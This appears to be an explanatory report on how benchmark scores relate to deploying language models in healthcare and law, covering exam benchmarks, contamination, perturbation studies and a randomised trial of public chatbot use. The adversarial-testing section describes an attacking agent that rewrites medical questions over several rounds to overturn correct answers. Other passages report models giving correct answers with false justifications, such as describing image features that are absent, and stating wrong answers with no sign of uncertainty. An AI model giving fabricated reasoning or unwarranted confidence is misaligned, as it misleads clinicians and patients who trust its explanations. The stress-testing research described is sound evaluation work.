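# Benchmark scores and the deployment of language models in healthcare, law and customer service

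## What benchmark scores measure and how they come to justify deployment

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nobody writes the answers into the program, where they could be looked up, so people have to test a model to find out how well it answers questions about subjects such as kidney disease or contract law.

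Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on equal terms. In medicine and law, the best-known benchmarks come from professional exams, and the leading models now score at or near the top of many of them. Companies cite those scores when they offer models to patients, doctors and lawyers. These scores alone don't show that a model is fit for that use, because it can do much worse, or occasionally better, in a clinic or a court than it did on the test. This difference is the benchmark–deployment gap.

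### What the exams contain and how a score comes about

To practise in the United States, most new doctors must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 covers the basic sciences in about 280 multiple-choice questions, and Step 2 covers clinical knowledge in about 316. Step 3 takes two days and has roughly 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 timed computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient's case. Human candidates get no percentage for Step 1, which has been pass or fail since January 2022, according to USMLE's *Score Reporting*.

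Many claims about how models do on "the licensing exam" rest on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and lists four options. The English test set has 1,273 questions and no simulations, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested models on the whole set in October 2026. The best-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, got 1,233 questions right and 40 wrong, a score of 96.86%.

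Even a rule this simple leaves room for choices. When a model returned no usable answer, Freyer and colleagues let it try again up to ten times, and they marked it wrong only if every attempt failed. The retries raised GLM-5's score from 89.71% to 94.97%, a larger difference than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The bar exam, which admits lawyers to practice, is more varied. Most US states have used the Uniform Bar Examination. Its publisher, NCBE, weights multiple-choice questions at 50%, essays at 30%, and performance tests at 20%, and each state sets its own pass mark on a 400-point scale. The multiple-choice half consists of 200 questions in six hours on seven subjects, from contracts to criminal procedure (NCBE, 2026), so a model that answers only these questions has taken half the exam by weight. NCBE also adjusts candidates' results for the difficulty of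 each sitting, so the national mean of 140.7 for July 2026 is not a count of right answers and cannot be compared with a model's percentage score. Ten jurisdictions moved to a redesigned exam that same month.

Essays and other open answers need a grader, which is now often another language model. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having 28 models answer 861 law exam questions and write 276 short analyses based on real Chinese judgments, then comparing the grades a model gave with those lawyers gave on a sample. The grades agreed closely on exam answers, with a correlation of 0.910 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation fell to 0.312 on the analyses of real cases. A score for open-ended legal work may therefore include a good deal of the grader's error, even though it looks the same as a score that anyone can check against an answer key.

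### Where scores stand in late 2026

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese national medical exam in August 2025. Later models have scored higher on other exams. For *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) obtained 7,485 official questions from the institute that sets them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% correctly on the exam that German students take after their second year and 98.37% on the one after their fifth. Students averaged 71% and 75%, respectively, on the questions without images.

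Models also score highly on multiple-choice tests in law. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a model that made no errors on an official version of the test that US law schools use for admission. On LegalBench, a broad collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 88.56%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* in October 2026. Scores are lower on essays. On *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams that require a complete written legal opinion, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.4 points out of 100, and the median among 32 models was 30.2.

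A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. MedQA is the standard example. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found no statistically significant difference among its four leading models, which scored between 93.9% and 94.7%. *Medmarks* (2026), which introduces a rival suite of tests, describes medical benchmarks in general as saturated, too narrow or too dependent on restricted data, but Nananukul and Kejriwal confine saturation to MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their best model scored 83.8%, short of the 90% that human experts reach.

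### Four links between a score and safe use

People who cite a score as a reason to use a model rarely spell the argument out. It has four links:

1. The score reflects the ability that the test claims to measure.
2. That ability covers the real task.
3. People who use the model get the benefit of it.
4. Better decisions bring better outcomes.

Each of these four claims is plausible, but the argument needs all of them to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

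A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test, for example, has high construct validity for spelling but very little for literary talent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to represent can lead to poorly supported science and to policy without robust evidence.

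A shortcut is a cue in a question that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. If the correct option is usually the longest, a candidate who knows no medicine can do well by picking the longest. The list of options is also a large cue, because it lets a candidate recognise an answer they could not have produced. Nananukul and Kejriwal took 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks and asked twelve models to answer them with the options removed. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, and the two models with special medical training lost the most.

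That is a big drop, but not all of it can be attributed to a lack of knowledge. Many exam questions ask for the best of four choices. Without those choices, several answers may be defensible, but the answer key still contains only one. Doctors would presumably lose points too. The result does show that a multiple-choice score overstates how often a model will give the expected answer without a list of options, which patients don't provide.

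The other threat is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which can raise its score without any greater ability. MedQA has been public for years, and Cirkel and colleagues cite a finding that 99.21% of its test questions leave a detectable trace in one large open collection of training text. That finding counted a shared run of eight words as a trace, which is a loose criterion because exam questions reuse stock phrases. Still, the leading models have very likely been trained on at least some of these questions.

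Contamination inflates these scores, but it does not look like their main source. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about one question in four. Some of those successes may be guesses from distinctive options, but many probably reflect memory. Across all twelve models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct than on the rest. If memory explains that entire difference, it adds about two points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true figure could be larger, because a model might remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. But for every model, the largest group of questions by far was the group it answered correctly and could not reconstruct.

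Much of the argument about benchmark scores depends on what people mean by "reasoning". It can mean reaching right answers on new problems, or reaching them by sound steps. A pupil who guesses the right rule from the wrong principle reasons only in the first sense.

The evidence that models solve new problems is now strong, at least for exam problems. Liu and colleagues tested four models on Japan's 2025 medical exam, which the government published after the models' training data ended, and found no significant difference between their scores on it and on the 2019 exam. Cirkel and colleagues looked at three models whose training data ended between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. If those models had relied on memorised questions, their scores should have dropped in the autumn. Their scores did drop slightly on the later-stage exam, but so did the scores of models whose training data covered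 both dates, which suggests that the autumn exam was harder.

Evidence that a model's reasoning steps are sound is harder to find. When Ku prevented models from writing out their thinking before they answered, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning, so writing the steps does help models reach some correct answers. Yet smaller models that had learned to imitate stronger ones produced full reasoning in the same format and scored far lower, so steps that look right are easy to produce. This matters more to lawyers and doctors than to examiners, because lawyers and doctors often have only the explanation and no answer key to check it against.

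Even if a score reflects medical or legal knowledge, that knowledge may not be enough for the job, and comparing a model with a person who passed the same exam can mislead. Candidates for Step 3 of the USMLE must have a medical degree, and the USMLE programme recommends that they have finished, or nearly finished, a year of postgraduate training. A medical board that sees a pass already knows that the candidate has spent years examining patients under supervision. The exam tests only part of what a doctor needs, and other institutions have checked the rest. A model that answers the same questions correctly has none of this background.

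A high score on text questions may not carry over to questions with images or to conversation. On the earlier German exam, Claude Opus 4.6 got 99.3% of the text questions right but 82.5% of those with images, and the open model Mistral Large 3 fell from 94.5% to 46.2%. Students' scores fell by only 7 points. MedQA gives the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to ask for them. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites research in which models had to gather the facts of MedQA cases through a simulated consultation, and scores on the original questions did not predict how well they did.

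Across the 28 models in *LegalScope*, exam scores correlated strongly (0.817) with scores on real-case analysis. Part of that correlation comes from the wide range of models tested, since a small, old model such as Llama 3.1 8B came last on both. Among stronger models, the two rankings differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than Kimi K3 on the exams (85.2 to 76.9) but lower on the cases (73.3 to 81.6). This suggests that exam scores are decent for screening out weak models but poor for choosing between good ones.

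A capable model may still fail to benefit its users, because people can fail to use good advice or defer to bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, as when a doctor approves a wrong dose because the software proposed it, though she would have caught the error on her own. A high average score may make this worse by giving her a good reason to check less. The tone of an answer gives users little warning that it is wrong. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026) tested three general-purpose chatbots on bar exam questions and found that 49 of their 52 wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

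Finally, a better decision has to improve someone's outcome. A correct diagnosis does little for a patient who cannot get the drug, and a sound legal argument does little for a client who has missed the deadline. Because recoveries and verdicts are slow and expensive to track, studies often measure a proxy outcome, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a reviewer's rating of the advice is a common proxy for the patient's recovery. Exam studies do not measure even a proxy outcome, and careful researchers acknowledge this. Cirkel and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to screen and compare models, not as a substitute for testing in a clinical workflow.

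### Who relies on the scores

Companies use benchmark scores to promote their products. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* recounts that OpenAI displayed GPT-4's bar exam result on various pages of its website when it launched the model in March 2023. In 2025 OpenEvidence, whose product answers doctors' clinical questions, advertised a perfect score on the medical licensing exam. Descrybe, a legal technology company, launched its own system in March 2026 by announcing that it had correctly answered all 200 questions on a practice bar exam, compared with 177 to 187 for three chatbots. The company ran the test itself, using a practice exam that anyone can buy, and acknowledges in its announcement that any of the systems may have been trained on the questions. It also says there that lawyers "deserve to make tool decisions based on real evidence", which directly invites them to buy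 the product based on its score.

Launch claims have since broadened. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, introduced its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report results on document processing, contract analysis, long research tasks and questions from human users. These tasks are closer to a lawyer's daily work than a bar exam is. However, the results are still the developer's own measurements, and Thomson leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 78.4 to 78.3 on the legal average.

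Researchers, too, sometimes treat a score as grounds for use. Liu and colleagues write of a "critical 95% accuracy threshold" for reliable educational and clinical applications, as if an exam score could establish all four links. They conclude more cautiously that models need substantial refinement and validation before they are used in patient care.

There is little direct evidence that benchmark scores drive the decisions of buyers and officials. Garcia and colleagues, who wrote as scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, call benchmarks a prevalent way to evaluate models and say that public leaderboards help practitioners choose among them. But they also warn at length about leaked questions and poor coverage of clinical work, so their paper doesn't show officials taking scores on trust. None of this shows that a hospital or law firm bought a tool because of its exam result.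 Vendors would presumably not advertise scores that customers ignored, but that is an inference from marketing, and vendors may misjudge what their customers care about.

Buyers also have constraints that leaderboards don't account for. Patient data generally cannot leave a hospital's control, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a clinical team can therefore often use only a model that runs on the hospital's own machines. This may rule out the highest-scoring model, but a benchmark can still help the hospital choose among the small models that remain. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which a hospital could plausibly host, are nearly the same size but scored 91.9% and 67.5% on MedQA.

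## Medical exam questions rewritten to test reasoning

A perturbation test alters exam questions in a controlled way to see whether a model's answers stay correct. If a model picks the right drug because it has worked out what is wrong with the patient, adding an irrelevant detail or reordering the options shouldn't change its choice. Removing a shortcut should lower the score of a model that relied on it. These tests therefore help check whether a score reflects medical ability, which is the first step in using the score as evidence of safe use.

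Almost any change to a medical exam question makes it harder or easier, for people as well as for models, so a lower score on the rewritten version has more than one possible explanation.

### Replacing the correct answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them, which became the test set. The other 32 probably failed this check because the second-best option may still be reasonable care when the best is removed.

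In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". The altered version removes that option and keeps the patient's details the same, so the candidate has to recognize that every remaining option is wrong. Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, with a prompt asking them to write out their reasoning.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
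|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.65%) | 57 of 68 (83.82%) | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.59%) | 54 of 68 (79.41%) | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88.24%) | 42 of 68 (61.76%) | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (92.65%) | 40 of 68 (58.82%) | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85.29%) | 33 of 68 (48.53%) | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.88%) | 29 of 68 (42.65%) | 38.24 |

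These counts come from the paper's table. Its running text lists three of the drops beside the wrong models.

GPT-4o answered 58 of the original questions correctly but only 33 of the altered ones. It must therefore have failed the altered versions of at least 25 (43%) of the 58 questions it had originally answered correctly. Anyone who saw only the original score would have thought the model knew what to do for all 58 patients.

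Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on the original and rewritten questions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. A lower score on the rewritten questions would then suggest that the model was matching patterns from its training data. They conclude that models should have only supportive roles, under human oversight, until they can handle unfamiliar cases.

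### Whether the drop shows pattern matching

The weak point in this argument is its premise that the reasoning stays the same. To answer the original question, a candidate only has to rank the options. A student who thinks option B is the most likely to be right will choose it and get the mark. In the altered version, she has to judge that each of the three remaining options is wrong, which takes more knowledge. A model with partial knowledge would therefore lose marks too, even if it wasn't relying on pattern matching.

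The design also makes "None of the other answers" the correct answer to all 68 altered questions and never offers it as a wrong option. The test therefore cannot separate a model's medical ability from a general tendency to choose or avoid that option, which would raise or lower its score throughout.

A drop also doesn't clearly point to memorised questions. A model that had memorised the original answer would be well placed to detect that it was missing. A model that could recognise familiar answers but not reject wrong ones should have picked one of the three remaining options nearly every time, but GPT-4o chose the new option 33 times, about twice as often as random guessing would produce.

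The sample is also small, at 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues report that every model's drop was statistically significant, using a test that looks only at questions whose result changed between the two versions. For DeepSeek-R1, the net change was six questions. Even if it lost six and gained none, an exact version of the test gives a probability of about 3% that a result this lopsided would occur by chance. The larger drops, of 23 to 26 questions, are too big to be flukes, whatever their cause.

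Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, which their developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This is consistent with the view that the other models were using shortcuts. It also suggests that the weakness was specific to a generation of models and may shrink in later ones.

The drop in accuracy seems to be smaller for newer models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models on 100 questions. When "None of the other answers is correct" replaced the right answer, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 92 correct answers to 82, GPT-5.5 from 94 to 88, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96 to 94. Shuffling the options didn't lower any model's score, with 92, 98 and 96 correct answers respectively.

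Part of this improvement may come from the prompt, which included a hint that one of the options meant the correct answer was missing or there was too little information. Bedi and colleagues gave no such hint, as far as their description shows. If the hint explains most of the difference, the older models may have been able to do the reasoning but failed to consider an option that is rarely correct on exams. Running the same models with and without the hint would settle this. Even with the hint, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 10 points, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's did without it.

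In a change that resembles clinical work more closely, the same study removed information from the question and offered the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option 80 times out of 100, GPT-5.5 83 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 85 times. In the other 15 to 20 cases, the models chose a different answer even though the option itself was a hint. I would not expect a patient to supply such a hint, or to know which fact is missing.

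### Questions that punish habit

Bedi and colleagues had no human baseline, so their results don't show how doctors would do on the altered questions. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both doctors and language models in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution to a problem that looks familiar, even when the solution no longer fits.

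One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood thinner, which medical texts often link to bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o raised the possibility of a bleed inside the skull, when the right response was to ask for more of the patient's history. Another question involves taking blood pressure on an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

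Five physicians averaged 66% on the full set. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Models trained specifically for medicine did worst, and some scored close to zero. Kim and colleagues also asked the models each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by no more than ten days. The leading models often repeated the same wrong answer, so consistency was a poor sign that an answer was right.

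The physicians who vetted Bedi and colleagues' questions judged that they required only knowledge doctors learn early, yet trained doctors got a third of them wrong. Unfamiliar wording and misleading cues evidently cause people to make mistakes too. A model's fall from 90% on ordinary questions to 50% on strange ones therefore overstates the weakness peculiar to models. The comparison with physicians, a difference of 14 points for the best model, is more informative.

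Even that difference needs careful interpretation, because Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit suspected weaknesses of language models. A set written to catch tired doctors might favour the models. Five physicians is also a small group. On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those and reliably wrong on eight. Models and doctors failed on partly different questions, which would help if one were used to check the other. The models date from around the end of 2024, so the scores are out of date.

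### Taking away the options and the images

Removing the answer options altogether is a more drastic change. It lowered the mean accuracy of the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 by 31 points. These models are much more recent than those in Bedi and colleagues' study, so newer models' progress with "None of the other answers" has not carried over to answering without options.

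Removing the answer options also widened the gap between small and large models. On MedQA with options, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7%. Without options, they scored 55.2% and 76.5%. Across the six pairs of models from the same developer, the larger model's average lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that chose a small model because it nearly matched a large one on the exam could find that it falls further behind when doctors type in their own questions, which don't come with answer options.

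Part of this drop may have occurred because models reasoned less without the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted the tokens, or short pieces of text, that each model processed and produced. Qwen 3.5 9B used an average of about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them, so it evidently reasoned far more when it had the options. The three models whose token use fell most, by a factor of roughly nine to eleven, also lost the most accuracy, and two of them were the medically specialised models. Their medical training may therefore explain less of their large losses than it seems to.

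Less reasoning cannot explain the whole effect, though. Qwen 3.7 Plus lost 28.9 points without the options, even though its token use fell only modestly, from about 2,600 per question to 2,000.

Researchers can also remove the images from questions that depend on a scan or photograph. A model that sees only the text should then do no better than chance. Researchers tried this with questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, chosen because the answer required the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1% and 67.4%. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing was arguably the best response.

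GPT-5's advantage over chance without the image seems to have come mostly from the original set of answer options. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones, one at a time, its text-only score fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, which is exactly chance. Beating chance without the image can be legitimate, because a patient's age and history make some diagnoses more likely than others, and a good doctor would use them. But if the history had pointed to the right diagnosis, it should still have done so with the new options.

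In another version, the researchers swapped the image for one that supported a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The written case stayed the same, so it conflicted with the new image, and some of the model's errors may have been reasonable attempts to reconcile the two. The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning and found correct answers with false justifications, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. A doctor who checked such an answer by reading the explanation would be relying on false information.

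### How much the models remember

Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, described earlier, suggests that contamination accounts for only a small part of the scores. The strongest models had almost the same accuracy on the questions they could not recreate from the options as on the whole set. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 88.6% on those questions and 89.8% overall.

Familiarity seems to matter more when the options are hidden. Accuracy was then 62.9% on the questions a model could reconstruct and 48.4% on the others, about twice the gap with the options shown. Memory may help a model produce an answer that it can no longer recognise from a list. But the wider gap could also arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct from their options.

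Nananukul and Kejriwal's further checks favour the second explanation. When they compared different models on the same question, which holds difficulty constant, the link between reconstructing a question and answering it correctly nearly disappeared. They also ran an AI model twice, as two separate raters, to inspect 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs judged that 107 could have come from the answer options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The inspection was a weak check, because the prompt had told the models not to invent details about the patient.

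A better check gave the models the first half of a question and asked them to complete it word for word. Naming the question's benchmark made no difference, on average, to how closely the completions matched the real text. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions produced with the benchmark named were nearly verbatim. Much of what looked like memory in the reconstruction test was therefore probably informed guessing.

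Some of the questions that every model misses may also have faulty answer keys. On 107 of the study's 3,076 questions, none of the twelve models chose the answer in the key. At least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of these. An AI audit judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative for 65 of the 107. No clinician has confirmed those judgements, and models can share a mistake. Still, when two models differ by a point near the top of the scale, faulty answer keys could account for the difference.

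### Irrelevant details and deliberate attacks

Patients' stories include many details that have no bearing on the diagnosis. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions and gave them to six models, most of them small. The models' answers differed from those they gave without the sentence in 1,097 of 5,400 cases (20.3%).

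The 20.3% figure is probably too high as a measure of bias. The added sentence also gave an age, which was 45 unless the question opened with one, so a case about a newborn could begin with a patient aged 45. Models also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, and the figure includes those changes. The result suggests that these models' answers are unstable and that race and sex account for an unknown part of the instability.

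Purkayastha and colleagues also asked each model to rewrite a case itself, with the smallest realistic change that would make a different option correct. In one question, a man who weighs 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, was asked to make 3,000 units the correct answer. It changed the man's weight to 100 kg, as someone who understood the formula would.

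Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B did best, with 63.3%, though it had answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The test is demanding, and many students who can calculate a dose might struggle to invent a good variation. Another AI model graded the attempts, and no clinician checked its grading. But the task has an advantage over the others, because remembering the original answer is little help in working out what would change it.

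*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents automatically rewrite questions. Models had a median score of 86% on the original MedQA questions, but the paper reports that the system overturned 94% of the answers they had initially got right.

The 94% depends heavily on the procedure. Pan and colleagues first told each model that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median score to 80%. They then took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly and used an attacking agent to alter them. The agent had six methods, such as inverting the question, adding wrong options, inserting a distracting story or planting a physiologically impossible detail. It chose its next attack based on the model's replies and continued for up to five rounds, and a wrong answer in any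 round counted as a failure.

An attacker with five attempts can overturn most of a model's correct answers even if the model answers correctly more often than not in each round. If every round had the same independent chance of success, a 43% chance would be enough to overturn 94% of the answers by the fifth round. For o4-mini, the most resistant model, the system succeeded in 69% of cases, which would require only a 21% chance per round. These estimates are rough because real rounds are not independent and most models failed within three. Still, they show why patients should not expect a 94% error rate. The procedure also starts only from correct answers, so it cannot detect any improvement in a model's answers.

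The results are still worrying, because an anxious patient may well add irrelevant details, repeat a false belief and keep pressing after the first reply. Pan and colleagues also found similar weaknesses outside multiple-choice exams. They took 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with grading criteria written by physicians, and tried to make models break a criterion that they had at first satisfied. These attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average against the six best models, which included o3, released by OpenAI in 2025. The figures for current models may be quite different.

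### Cases that unfold in stages

All these tests alter single questions, whereas a doctor treating a patient makes a series of decisions about what could be wrong, which tests to order, what the diagnosis is, and how to treat it. A study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 tested models on each step of that series. It collected 16,254 responses from 21 models on 29 standardised cases, as Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models* recounts.

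Overall, the models answered between 81% and 90% of the questions correctly. They scored between 64% and 78% on a composite score that penalises a model for being weak at any one stage. The second range is lower because the same answers were scored under a different rule. An average can conceal a weakness at an essential stage. For example, a model that scored 95% on four stages and 40% on a fifth would still average 84%.

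Models were weakest at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They did much better at naming the final diagnosis once they had the examination findings and test results. Most licensing-exam questions resemble that later stage, because they supply the relevant findings and ask for a single answer. In practice, doctors make the list first and use it to decide which tests to order, so they may never test for a condition that is missing from it.

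## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

Exam questions, even altered ones, describe the patient in a doctor's words. Someone who falls ill at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, make sense of the reply and choose what to do next. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and most of the people asking presumably have no medical training.

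In a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had certain symptoms, then work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some had a chatbot to help them and some did not. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

### How the Oxford experiment worked

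Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, along with irrelevant facts that participants had to filter out. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best disposition, meaning where the patient should seek care. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

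The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Between August and October 2024, participants completed up to two scenarios each, until each of the four groups had produced 600 responses.

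For each scenario, participants chose a disposition and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. The disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key, with some allowance for misspellings.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in less than 44.2%.

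The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34% of chatbot users were right, about 48% of the control group were. The groups did not differ significantly on disposition, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Chatbot users in the study did worse than other participants at naming conditions, but about as well at deciding what care to seek (the disposition). Their results on naming conditions support Bean and colleagues' conclusion, in an online summary of the study, that "people are better off not using chatbots". But the disposition matters more directly to a patient's safety, because someone who goes to the emergency department will get a diagnosis there.

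Part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% in identifying conditions may come from participants giving shorter lists. An answer needed only one right condition to be scored as correct, which favours long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition can easily name more. On disposition, where each answer was a single choice, the fall was only about 12 points. The models alone got 44% of dispositions wrong, so even perfect communication with users would have left many people with bad advice.

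### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched each conversation for the conditions the chatbot had mentioned, which shows how much of the loss occurred before the participant decided.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
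| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In roughly a third of conversations, the participant never saw a relevant condition. Command R+ had the lowest score on the full scenarios but the highest in conversation. The margins of error in conversation were about six points either way, so its lead may be due to chance, but users of the other two models had no advantage despite those models' higher scores on the full scenarios.

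Participants then lost about half of the remaining accuracy when they chose their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

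Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant whose scenario described gallstones reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

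The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. The 30 conversations don't support that figure, because the researchers chose them at random and some went well. It is also debatable whether an incomplete first message is the user's error, since patients give doctors incomplete accounts too, and doctors ask for the rest.

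The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model wrote mainly about one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot advised a participant in the UK to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

In the best-known example, two people asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain that can kill. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other also described a stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

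Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes had so large an effect. In this case, though, a plausible reason is that a sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would also have worried more about the second message. The first participant didn't mention that the headache was sudden, although the scenario said so. But a doctor would have asked how the headache began, whereas GPT-4o reassured the participant without asking.

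Some participants also judged the advice by poor clues. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though their decisions had been no better. Users' willingness to recommend a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

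### Whether exam questions or simulated patients could have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have revealed the problem in advance. They gave the three models 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but a model's accuracy on questions about a condition was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

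Only six of the exam questions concerned tinnitus and only ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, so some of the exam scores were too imprecise to predict much. The experiment also tested only three models, so it cannot show whether exam scores separate good chatbots from bad ones across a wider range of models. It does show that users could fail to recognise a condition even when the model scored highly on exam questions about it.

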